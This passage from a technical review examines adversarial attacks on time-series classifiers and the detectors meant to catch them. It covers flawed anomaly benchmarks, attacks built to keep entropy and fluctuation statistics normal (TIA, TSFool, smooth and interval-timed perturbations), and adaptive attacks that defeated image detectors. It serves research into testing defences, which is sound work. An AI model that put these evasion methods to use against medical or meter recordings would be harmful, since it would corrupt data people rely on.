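Suppose two detectors are equally good and both beat guessing on all 85 datasets. Their average ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, with guessing last, which gives a test statistic of 127.5, well above the 6.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. This result shows only that at least one detector beat guessing, so any comparison between the two detectors has to come from the second stage of the test.

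Both stages assume that the datasets are independent, and Swelam and colleagues object that many are not. Several channels of one recording can become several datasets, each counted separately. Related tasks on similar data have the same effect. At least nine of the 85 datasets in the 2015 edition consist of finger-bone outlines, so a detector that suits smooth outlines wins nine times on what is nearly one problem. One remedy is to average the results within each source before ranking.

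### Controls with ordinary noise

A test with only clean and attacked series can't show whether a detector responds specifically to tampering or to any disturbance. On two datasets, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also included series with ordinary noise of the same power as the attack. The results should include a separate false-alarm rate for these noisy series, which is the share of them that the detector flags.

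False alarms on noisy recordings can make up most of a detector's alarms. Suppose one recording in 1,000 is adversarial, 2% of the unaltered recordings are noisy, and the detector flags 90% of those. It would then flag about 18 unaltered recordings per 1,000 because of noise, in addition to its ordinary false alarms. A paper that tests only on an archive's low-noise series would not count those 18.

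Noise is also a useful control for the attack. If random changes of ±0.1 lower the classifier's accuracy about as much as FGSM does, the classifier is fragile and the attack has achieved little more than ordinary recording noise would. A fair comparison reports the classifier's accuracy and the share of series the detector flags for the original, noisy and attacked series. The detector is most convincing when it flags attacked series far more often than series with equally strong noise, but one that flags both may still be useful where noisy recordings can easily be repeated.

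### Benchmarks for ordinary anomalies

Researchers use a separate group of datasets to test anomaly detection, which usually means finding the part of a long recording where something unusual happened, such as a pump failing or a heart skipping a beat. No attacker is involved, and the anomaly doesn't have to fool a model. A high score on these datasets is therefore not evidence that a method can detect adversarial series, although the two tasks often share methods.

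Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that the most popular of these datasets, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a collection known as OMNI, can't support the comparisons that researchers make with them. They describe four flaws:

- *Triviality.* One line of code, which mostly looks for unusually large steps between neighbouring values, solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%).
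- *Unrealistic density.* In some NASA test series, more than half of the data is a single stretch marked as anomalous. In most real settings, they expect the chance of an anomaly to be only slightly above zero.
- *Wrong labels.* A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that stood out as much, such as Independence Day and a large street protest. A detector that found those would lose marks for it.
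- *Run-to-failure bias.* Many recordings stop soon after something breaks, so a detector that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh got the 86.1% figure by searching for settings that solved each series individually. That requires knowing the answers, so nobody could deploy their line of code as a detector. They reply that complex detectors often have ten or more settings of their own. The result does show, as they argued, that most of the anomalies are easy to separate.

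They urged researchers to abandon the four collections and offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which is separate from the similarly named classification archive. Each of its test series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. For one series, they took force readings from the right foot of a person with a limp and replaced one step with a step by the left foot.

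Later work accepts much of the criticism but disputes parts of it. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), a survey, agrees that most popular datasets are unsuitable but defends the run-to-failure pattern, arguing that a real system is more likely to work normally and then fail than to do the reverse. *PaAno* (2026) counts the restriction to one anomaly per series as a flaw, because real recordings can have several or none. It uses a newer benchmark with corrected labels, TSB-AD, and drops point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any point inside. This rule can make weak detectors look strong.

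Two of the four flaws have close counterparts in tests for tampering. A mixture that is two-thirds adversarial has a higher proportion of anomalies than the NASA series that Wu and Keogh reject, and an archive of attacked copies that includes failed attacks is mislabeled in much the same way. Triviality is easy to check for with the sum of squared second differences from the first section, which takes one line of code. A new detector should have to beat that sum on the same series, at the same false-alarm rate, before anyone credits chaos or recurrence for the result.

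## Attacks that keep the measured statistics normal

FGSM and BIM leave a sawtooth pattern in the signal, but an attack can fool a classifier without leaving one. Kim and colleagues studied why detectors based on entropy and fluctuation catch these two attacks so easily, found two causes, and built an attack that avoids both. Other attacks limit their traces for different reasons, such as hiding the changes from the human eye or keeping the series in its true class. Only some of their designers tested them against a detector.

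### Why FGSM and BIM are easy to catch

FGSM and BIM set the same limit on the change at every time step, so where the series varies little, the change obscures the signal. In the example series that Kim and colleagues examined, BIM raised the sample entropy at every template length tested. The increase was largest for short templates, where the loss of the local trend is easiest to see.

FGSM and BIM also change far more steps than they need to. Most of their successful series had changes at more than 80% of the steps. The table gives the measures for the example series, including two attempts, described in an earlier section, to reduce the unneeded changes. The last row shows the new attack, the trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA).

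| Version of the series | Steps changed | Sample entropy | DFA fluctuation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| BIM | 100% | 0.30 | 0.11 | Yes |
| BIM with about half its changes undone | 51% | 0.29 | 0.09 | Yes |
| SparseFool | 3.1% | 0.08 | 0.12 | Yes |
| TIA | 3.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |

TIA changed five steps and left both measures unchanged to two decimal places. It took 0.06 seconds for the series, compared with 24.6 seconds for the search that undid half of BIM's changes.

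### Scaling the change to the signal

TIA's first principle is to make large changes only where the signal already varies a lot. For each time step, the attack computes the signal's spread σ(t) over a short window, and divides it by the largest such spread in the series. The allowance at that step is

ε(t) = ε · σ(t) / σ_max

The attack enforces this allowance loosely, by subtracting a penalty from the loss it maximizes. The penalty grows as the changes depart from their allowances, and it applies only while the classifier mislabels the altered series. The attack can therefore use the full budget to cause a wrong label and then reshape the change.

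Suppose one series contains both the flat and steep stretches from the first section, and the steep stretch has the largest spread in the series. The flat stretch's spread is about 1.2% of that, so its allowance drops from 0.1 to 0.0012.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat stretch, clean | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Changed by 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.090 | 0.120 | 0.120 | −0.090 | 0.100 |
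| Changed by 0.0012 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The standard deviation now rises by about 1%, whereas before it rose nearly twelvefold. Sample entropy hardly changes either, because its tolerance depends on the spread of the whole series, and changes of 0.0012 are far too small to stop quiet stretches from matching each other.

The steep stretch keeps the full allowance of 0.1, and there the same attack still raises the sum of squared second differences from 0 to 0.40 and the fluctuation F(3) by half. A straight slope has a large spread, which permits a large perturbation, but it is smooth, so an added zigzag changes both statistics. Scaling by spread therefore keeps the statistics close to normal in the quiet parts but not on the slopes.

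### Confining the change to a few intervals

The second principle is to leave most of the series unchanged, which avoids much of that evidence. TIA adds up the classifier's gradient over short windows and changes only the intervals where the sum is large. If the attack hasn't worked halfway through, TIA gradually adds more intervals. When Kim and colleagues limited BIM to the same share of time steps but chose the intervals at random, it fooled the classifiers less often than TIA on every dataset.

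Changing five steps out of 128, as in the example, can change sample entropy only slightly. With a template length of 2, each comparison involves runs of three values. Changing five neighbouring steps affects only 7 of the 126 runs, so about 89% of the pairs of runs stay the same. Changing five scattered steps could affect 15 runs and leave only about 78% of the pairs unchanged.

Fluctuation analysis pools squared gaps over the whole series, which dilutes a short change. If the clean series has F(5) = 0.08, random changes of ±0.1 at every step would raise it to about 0.10, but the same changes at five of 128 steps would raise it only to about 0.081. SparseFool also changes very few steps, but it still raised the fluctuation because its changes can be any size.

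Intervals may also work because of how TIA scores them. As the paper writes the rule, TIA sums the signed gradients in a window, so a window scores highly when most of them have the same sign. The attack then tends to lift the whole interval together, producing a small bump with two edges. This disturbs the steps between the edges much less than a sawtooth would.

### How much the detector loses

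Kim and colleagues tested TIA on the same 55 datasets as FGSM and BIM, with the same budget and the same kind of detector. In a second experiment, they put such a detector in front of the classifier and counted an attack as successful only if it evaded the detector and fooled the classifier.

| Network under attack | Detector's accuracy on TIA | Success, FGSM | Success, BIM | Success, TIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
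| Fully connected | 0.62 | 6% | 7% | 41% |
| Convolutional | 0.64 | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| LSTM | 0.61 | 6% | 15% | 44% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the average accuracies for the older attacks were between 0.78 and 0.88. When half the series are attacked, an accuracy of 0.62 means that the detection rate is only 24 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags 10% of clean series would therefore catch 34% of TIA series at an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 86% at 0.88.

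The success rates are stronger evidence against the defence than the accuracies, because the detector in that experiment had trained on examples of all three attacks, including TIA. A defender would rarely have examples of a new attack to train on.

Accuracy again varied widely between datasets. The detector's accuracy on TIA stayed at 0.75 or higher for all three networks on six datasets: the outlines of fish, cars and diatoms, the spectra of coffee and olive oil, and the brightness curves of stars. These series are all smooth, so even a short bump can stand out. On electricity use by large kitchen appliances, accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.51, although the same measures had detected BIM's attack on the fully connected network with an accuracy of 0.97.

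TIA isn't always the best choice for an attacker. Against the LSTM, it had a lower success rate than BIM on eight datasets, including one set of heartbeats, ECG5000, where it succeeded 5.7% of the time and BIM 11.0%. (In the paper's table of success rates, the rows for the other two networks seem to be out of order. The figures beside ECG200, which has 100 test series, include 2.40% and 6.58%, which no count out of 100 can give. The averages don't depend on the order.)

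The two experiments are also hard to reconcile in places. On olive oil, the detector's accuracy of 0.75 against attacks on the LSTM means it caught at least half of the TIA series, if normal and adversarial series were equally common in the test set. But in the second experiment, every TIA series fooled both the detector and the LSTM. The detector trained on all three attacks must have been much worse at recognising TIA on that dataset, and the paper doesn't explain why.

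### Which principle does more

An ablation adds each principle to BIM separately and measures the detector's average accuracy again.

| Attack | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| BIM with scaled changes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| BIM confined to intervals | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Both (TIA) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Scaling the changes removes between 39% and 54% of the detector's advantage over guessing, depending on the network, and confining them removes between 52% and 62%. Scaling the confined changes as well lowers the detector's accuracy by only another 0.01 or 0.02. The effects overlap because both methods reduce the number of quiet steps that the attack disturbs. This suggests that measures computed over a whole series are the weak point, since an attack can dilute its effect on them by changing less of the series.

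### Is the attack undetectable?

The averages of 0.61 to 0.64 are well above chance over 55 datasets, so they don't quite support the paper's description of TIA as "almost undetectable" by the earlier outlier detector. Even a detector slightly better than guessing can be useful if the attacker has to succeed many times in a row. At a detection rate of 34%, an attacker who altered ten recordings independently would avoid every alarm less than 2% of the time.

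Kim and colleagues also show that the entropies and fluctuations of TIA series have much the same distributions as those of clean series. One of their examples for both measures is Olive oil, a dataset where the detector stayed at 0.75 or higher. Several measures combined can still separate TIA series from clean ones even when the distributions of each measure overlap.

The paper's conflicting averages for FGSM and BIM make little difference here, because TIA's average of 0.62 is 0.17 to 0.24 lower than all of them.

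A more important limitation is that TIA never computes the detector's score or tries to lower it. Although the paper calls it an adaptive attack, TIA is based only on general knowledge of what the measures respond to. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would do against an attacker who optimises against it directly. Such an attacker could probably reduce its accuracy below 0.61.

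The detector also learned from attacked series, unlike the one-class detector of Abdu-Aguye and colleagues. The tests did not include the recurrence detector. Changing five steps out of 128 alters at most 8% of the entries in a recurrence plot, in a cross about five entries wide. Opening and closing with a narrower window would mostly leave the cross in place, so the detector might miss it, but its local normalisation could pick up the edges.

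### Keeping summary statistics or shapes close

Some attacks restrict statistics for a reason unrelated to detectors. A small change at every step can carry a series further from the original than the distance between two classes, in which case the classifier may be right to change its label. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa replace the cap on each step with a cap on each of several statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis (which describes how heavy the tails are):

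|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic Sᵢ

Belkhouja and Doppa's attack applies a polynomial to the series instead of adding a perturbation. With a degree of 2, each value x becomes a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², and the coefficients can differ from step to step. Gradient descent finds coefficients that produce the desired label and keep the statistics close to the original's. For a single series, an added perturbation can produce any result that a polynomial can, because the perturbation can be the difference between the altered series and the original. This contradicts their claim that polynomials reach adversarial series that no added perturbation can. The polynomial has an advantage when one set of coefficients has to work on many inputs, because the change then depends on the input.

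These constraints would help an attacker evade a detector that uses the same statistics. *DODEM* and the solar-power detector both include several plain statistics among their features. But the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis all ignore the order of the values, so an attack can keep them fixed and still change the entropy. In the twelve-step example from the entropy section, the attack changed all three by about 1% to 2%, while the sample entropy rose from 0 to 0.69. An attacker could constrain entropy too, but would need to approximate it, because it is computed from counts of matches, which don't change smoothly. The paper's abstract reports that the attack fools networks and that training on it makes them more robust, but it doesn't mention any detector.

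*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) changes the measure of distance instead. Dynamic time warping compares two series after stretching and compressing time to line them up. The series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 have a Euclidean distance of 1.41 but a warping distance of 0, because a shift of one step makes the peaks coincide. A cap on the warping distance therefore permits this change, which a cap of 0.1 on the change in value at each step would rule out.

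A change of timing can leave the set of values unchanged, so the mean, the spread and every other statistic that ignores order stay the same. If the attack moves only one peak in a long recording, most template matches should also be unaffected. A detector that measures the intervals between peaks would be more likely to catch the change. In heartbeats, though, timing is part of the diagnosis, so shifting enough beats could make a regular rhythm irregular, and the altered label might then be correct. The abstract of this paper doesn't mention a detector either.

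### Hiding inside the original class

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, argue that the smallest change isn't always the least noticeable. A series that has moved a short way towards another class may look stranger than one that has moved further but stayed among its own kind. They measure this with a "Camouflage Coefficient":

C = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

The true class is i, and j is the wrong class the classifier assigns. For each class, m is the average series and d is the average distance of the class's members from m. If both classes have d = 2, and an altered series lies 3 from the average of its true class and 6 from the average of the wrong one, then C = 0.5. When C is above 1, the series is closer to the wrong class relative to each class's d, so the classifier's answer is no longer surprising.

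To get a low coefficient, TSFool looks for a clean series that lies deep inside its class but that the classifier gets wrong. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the label changes. Finally, it adds a little random noise to push the series over the boundary. Wang and colleagues designed the method for recurrent networks, whose gradients are awkward to compute, and it works from the classifier's outputs.

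The altered series is almost a blend of two real ones, so it should stay inside a boundary drawn around raw clean series. Its entropy and fluctuation will probably stay normal too, because the change comes from natural differences between signals. However, the attacker has to move the series towards a suitable one that the classifier already gets wrong, and can attack only series near it. This is enough to show that the classifier can be fooled, but it may not help someone who wants to alter one particular patient's recording.

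Wang and colleagues tested whether TSFool's series could be detected, using four anomaly-detection methods and two studies with human judges. They report that the series remained hard to notice. Their experiments covered 11 datasets.

### Smooth changes

Pialla and colleagues took on the sawtooth itself. Their attack, which they first described in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022), adds a penalty that grows with the difference between neighbouring values of the perturbation. In its simplest form, the penalty is

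Σ |η(t+1) − η(t)|

A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 for 100 steps has a penalty of 19.8. One that rises gradually to 0.1 and returns to 0 has a penalty of 0.2, however many steps it takes. The attack therefore tends to produce slow, smooth perturbations. Pialla and colleagues found that these were harder to see with the naked eye and that adversarial training made classifiers more robust to them.

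A slow swell should barely change second differences, high-frequency power or short-window fluctuation, because over a few steps it looks like part of the trend. Sample entropy should also change little. Longer windows, or a comparison with the typical shape of a heartbeat, would be more likely to reveal it.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) later tested this smooth attack in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, using neural networks they trained to recognise attacked series on six UCR datasets. These detectors had an average F1 score of 0.76 against a plain iterative attack, 0.36 against the smooth attack, and 0.12 against an attack that takes the detector's output into account. Lower scores are better for the attacker. But the smooth attack did the least damage to the classifiers, whose average F1 score was 0.38 under it, compared with 0.14 under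 the plain attack and 0.26 under the one that used the detector.

The comparison favours the attacks somewhat, because Sokerin and colleagues report each attack's best result across many settings. They also trained the detector for the smooth attack on a version of the attack without smoothing. Even so, the ordering suggests that smoothness helps an attacker a lot and knowing the detector helps more.

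Making an attack less visible to people can expose it to detectors. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, attribute the visibility of attacks to low-frequency components, such as square waves, and to changes spread over the whole series. Confining the perturbation to part of the series should help hide it from both people and statistical detectors, as TIA shows. Moving its power to higher frequencies may also make it less noticeable to people, but would add the fine jitter that entropy and short-window fluctuation measure.

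### Choosing when to attack a forecast

A meter produces readings continuously, so an attacker can also choose when to tamper. INTARG, the forecasting attack of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, tampers with fewer than 10% of time steps. It computes a prediction interval with each forecast, which is a range meant to contain the next reading. When the interval is wider than most of the recent ones, the attack applies FGSM or an iterative method at that step.

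This rule seems to time the attack for when the forecaster is least certain, often during peaks in demand, because a wide interval normally means low confidence. The paper explains the rule as attacking when the forecaster is most confident, but it also says elsewhere that the intervals widen when demand is volatile. Attacking at uncertain times would still help the attack hide, as TIA's scaled changes do, because a disturbance is less conspicuous where the signal already moves a lot.

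INTARG alters so few steps that statistics computed over a whole day or week would stay close to normal. If a tenth of the steps move by 0.1, the perturbation has a tenth of the power it would have if every step moved that far. A detector that examines short windows would be weakened less, because each altered step can still move by the full budget.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances from an input to nearby points to estimate how many directions the data vary in around it. The detector works on the forecaster's internal representation, so the results don't carry over directly to entropy or DFA. The table gives its F1 scores on household electricity data with a budget of 0.05. The comparison attack alters a similar share of steps but ignores the prediction interval.

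| Method of computing the change | INTARG | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| BIM | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| Iterative with momentum | 0.018 | 0.581 |

INTARG had the lower score in all 18 comparisons over two datasets and three budgets. Most of its F1 scores were around 0.2, close to what a useless detector would get. If 10% of steps are adversarial, flagging every step gives an F1 score of 0.18. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say that the detector still caught a large fraction of the attacks, and that the scores were low because it also raised many false alarms on clean steps.

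Under INTARG, the forecasting error was up to 2.17 times as high as under the comparison attack on the household data, and 2.42 times as high on a second set of homes. These ratios don't show how much INTARG raised the error above that of clean forecasts. They also cover only the attacked steps, and INTARG picks steps that are probably harder to forecast even without an attack.

### Attacks built for speed

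Some new attacks are not designed to avoid detection. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce perturbations. The attack is fast because the trained network needs only one pass per series and no gradients from the classifier. In its standard form, GENADA keeps only the sign of each output and multiplies it by the budget, so the single-step version changes every value by the full budget. The tests used budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the usual size on the UCR archive.

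Such a change could affect any of the measures in this report, and a detector that catches FGSM should detect it easily. Baronov and colleagues did not test a detector. They acknowledge visible artefacts in their series, although some looked smoother than those from an iterative attack, and they leave stealth to future work.

The generator's speed could still matter to a defender. An attacker could add a smoothness penalty to the generator's loss function, or a penalty for departing from normal entropy and fluctuation. Baronov and colleagues suggest adding the output of a trained detector. The attacker would do the extra computation needed for evasion once, during training, and could then produce each altered series almost immediately.

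## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

The trend-adaptive interval attack lowers a detector's accuracy without computing the detector's score. A fully adaptive attacker knows how the detector computes its score and searches for an altered series whose score stays in the normal range. Researchers have tested few time-series detectors against such an attacker, but they have tested image detectors this way since 2017, so most of the evidence comes from images.

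### The attacker's problem

Let s(x) be the detector's outlier score, which is higher for more unusual series, and let τ be its threshold. For a clean series x with label y, the adaptive attacker needs a perturbation η that satisfies three conditions:

‖η‖∞ ≤ ε,  f(x + η) ≠ y,  s(x + η) ≤ τ

A detector-unaware attack ignores the third condition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, and that only the limits in the threat model, such as the budget, restrict the attack.

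The usual approach combines the last two conditions into one quantity and maximises it within the budget:

L(f(x′), y) − c · max(0, s(x′) − τ)

The second term is zero once the series passes the detector, so the attacker gains nothing by making it look any more normal. The weight c balances the two goals.

The goals can conflict, because the change that best fools the classifier may also raise the outlier score. Suppose that moving the series one unit in some direction raises the classifier's loss by 1 and the outlier score by 0.6. Moving it one unit in a second direction, at right angles to the first, leaves the loss unchanged and raises the score by 0.8. The attacker can go 0.8 units forward in the first direction and 0.6 units backward in the second, which still moves the series one unit overall. The loss then rises by 0.8 instead of 1, and the outlier score stays the same because the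 two effects on it cancel.

An attacker can change a long series in many ways with little effect on the detector's measures. If a detector computes six smooth measures from 1,000 values, there are at least 994 independent directions in which a very small change leaves all six the same to first order. With 37 measures, as in *DODEM*, there are at least 963. The detector is hard to evade only if the changes that fool the classifier lie mostly in the few remaining directions, or if the attacker needs changes so large that the first-order approximation fails.

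A search can also fail when a solution exists. The attack may fail to evade the detector if c is too small, or fail to change the label if c is too large. The two gradients can also cancel, which stops the search. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a detector unless the tester can show that the search worked properly.

### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew its design but had to train a copy on separate data. All three used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to the input, measured by Euclidean distance.

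Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. One used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA, but its best version caught 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. The statistical test of Grosse and colleagues had needed only 50 inputs to detect most earlier attacks, but it failed to distinguish 100 altered digits, or 10,000 altered photographs, from clean ones.

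The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. The table gives results for three of them on handwritten digits. Its last two columns give the average Euclidean size of the attacker's change to the image.

| Detector | Detection rate, unaware attacker | Change that fools the classifier | Change that fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra outlier class in the classifier | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
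| Separate neural network | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The two detectors with the highest detection rates were the easiest to evade. An attacker who knew about either one had to change the time series only about 10% more to evade it. Detection rates against an unaware attacker therefore don't reliably predict how much harder a detector makes an informed attack.

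Another of the ten detectors closely resembles a one-class SVM. It uses a radial kernel to measure how similar the classifier's internal features for a new image are to those for clean training images with the same label, then averages the similarities. On photographs, it was useless even against an attacker who didn't know about it, because it scored 80% of the adversarial images as more normal than their originals. On digits, evading it took an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

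That attack could imitate the score using only 100 of the defender's training digits, chosen at random. It worked just as well when the attacker had only the 5% of the data that the defender had left unused. If this carries over to time series, a hospital would gain little by keeping its normality model secret, since an attacker could build a similar one from public heartbeat recordings.

A detector based on principal components, the main patterns of variation in the data, separated clean and altered digits well, but only because of a quirk of the dataset. Carlini and Wagner traced the result to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in clean digits and slightly above 0 after an attack. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on photographs. Detectors could look effective for the same reason on time-series datasets in which short recordings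 are padded with a constant.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen of these defences, some of them detectors, and substantially weakened every one using existing tools. The designers had usually tried a more complicated attack than necessary, or reused one that had worked against a different defence.

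One of the detectors adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores for each label change. The scores are expected to change more for adversarial images than for clean ones. The new attack lowered the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to 0%.

This detector had easily caught the standard PGD attack because PGD changes an image until the classifier is abnormally confident in the wrong label. It had also easily caught Carlini–Wagner, another standard attack, because that one stops just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the answer. The new attack made the classifier's scores match those for a real image of another class, so the classifier's confidence and its stability under noise both looked ordinary. An equivalent attack on a time-series detector would imitate the entropy and fluctuation of one real series from the wrong class.

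Another of the thirteen is a group of networks trained to differ in their wrong answers. Its designers attacked it for ten steps, but its measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the attack runs long enough. The table shows its accuracy on photographs as the testers improved the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
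| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The iterative attacks on Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's recurrence detector also used only ten steps, so more steps might have made them stronger. The four attacks tested, FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD, offer limited variety, because the last three are so similar that a defence that stops one will probably stop the others.

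An adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is another warning sign. An attacker who knows the detector can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so a lower success rate means the adaptive version is badly designed. ILID's adaptive test shows this sign because the detector caught slightly more of the adaptive series than of the ordinary ones.

### Measures that are hard to differentiate

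Sample entropy counts matches between templates, and a count has no useful gradient. If two templates are 0.20 apart and the tolerance is 0.19, moving them 0.005 closer doesn't change the count, while moving them 0.01 closer adds a match. Thresholded recurrence plots and permutation entropy also lack a useful gradient. Standard gradient attacks therefore have no direction to follow, which could make a detector built on these measures look robust.

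One of the thirteen image defences used this effect deliberately. It kept the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input made the predictions jump. Its designers reported an accuracy of 50.0% under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. The testers smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the defence had even undone the benefit of adversarial training.

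Averaging a match count over nearby series would smooth it in the same way. An attacker could also replace the yes-or-no match with a score that rises gradually as two templates get closer, search with that score, and check the result with the real detector. Short series need little computation. A series of 100 steps has 4,753 pairs of templates when m = 2, so 20,000 evaluations take about 95 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

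An attacker with many working variants of one altered series, like the 1,000 that Han and colleagues produced, doesn't need the detector's gradient, because only one variant has to pass. If each of the 1,000 had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly pass, although variants of the same trace are not independent.

### Randomly chosen parts of the signal

A detector can also compute its measures on a random selection of windows or subsamples, so the attacker doesn't know which parts it will examine. The attacker then needs a perturbation that works for most selections, and this usually has to be larger.

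Randomly switching off parts of the network was the most effective idea among the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017. They first attacked it with the method that had defeated the others, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced the attack's failure to a poorly scaled loss function. They then looked for changes that made many randomly altered copies of the network all give the wrong label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, it needed changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

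Randomness can force an attacker to make larger changes, and a fivefold increase might be enough to expose the attack on signals where changes are harder to hide than in a photograph. But randomness also gives the attacker extra chances. If a randomised detector lets a certain adversarial series through 10% of the time, an attacker who can submit that series ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The defender could prevent this by making the same random choice every time a given series is submitted, but the attacker could then submit slightly different copies.

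### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although that classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits the advantage of detection, which many researchers turned to because it seemed easier than classifying altered inputs correctly.

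Here, the detector and the classifier it protects count as one system, which either labels an input or flags it. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean series x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or flags every series within ε of x. A system that flags every input is not robust, because it flags x instead of labeling it.

The new classifier has to label a series x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. It works as follows.

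1. Run the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, use it.
2. If the system flags x̂, search all series within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the system accepts, and use that series' label.

If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the system flags x̂, the search will find a series that the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find another series z first. Since z and x both lie within ε/2 of x̂, z lies within ε of x. The system is robust at that distance and accepts z, so z's label is also correct.

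With ε = 0.1, if an attacker raises one value in the clean series from 1.00 to 1.05, the search covers values from 1.00 to 1.10. If it stops at 1.08, the result is still only 0.08 from the clean value. Searching a whole series this way is much harder, because a spacing of 0.01 gives 11 possible values per time step, and a series of 100 steps has about 10¹⁰⁴ candidates.

The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. This detector is slow, and it flags any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently.

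### Applying the result to a time-series claim

To compare published detectors with classifiers, Tramèr adds the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's error rate on clean data. The system's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus this sum, as long as no attack within the budget is stronger than those tested.

Kim and colleagues' detector had an average accuracy of 0.87 on BIM attacks against the fully connected network, with a budget of 0.1. If half the test series were attacked, its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 26%. Suppose the classifier mislabels another 10% of clean series. If the result held for every attack with a budget of 0.1, there would be a classifier that labels at least 64% of series correctly under any attack with a budget of 0.05. Under the trend-adaptive interval attack, the detector's accuracy was 0.62, and the same calculation gives 14%.

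A tester can then check whether the 64% is plausible. If the best adversarially trained classifier for the same data reaches 40% at a budget of 0.05, the detector's designers have either made a breakthrough in classification or used weak attacks. Weak attacks are usually the more likely explanation. The slow classifier needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

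Tramèr made this comparison for 14 image detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best then known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that budget. Another was tested with a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. With that budget, an attacker could turn one digit into another, and a detector shouldn't get credit for resisting such a change.

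A detector's claims can pass the comparison and still be false. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise-based one whose detection rate fell from 71.4% to 0%. It passed because its claims implied a robust accuracy of 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier had reached.

The theorem does not rule out a robust detector or prove that the slow classifier can't exist. A detector could also still withstand changes up to twice as large as a classifier can, which might matter in practice. The strongest proven results for photographs fit this pattern, with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for a classifier at one budget and 37% for a detector at twice that budget. A detector that stops only unaware attackers may still be worth having, but its designers should not claim that it stops others.

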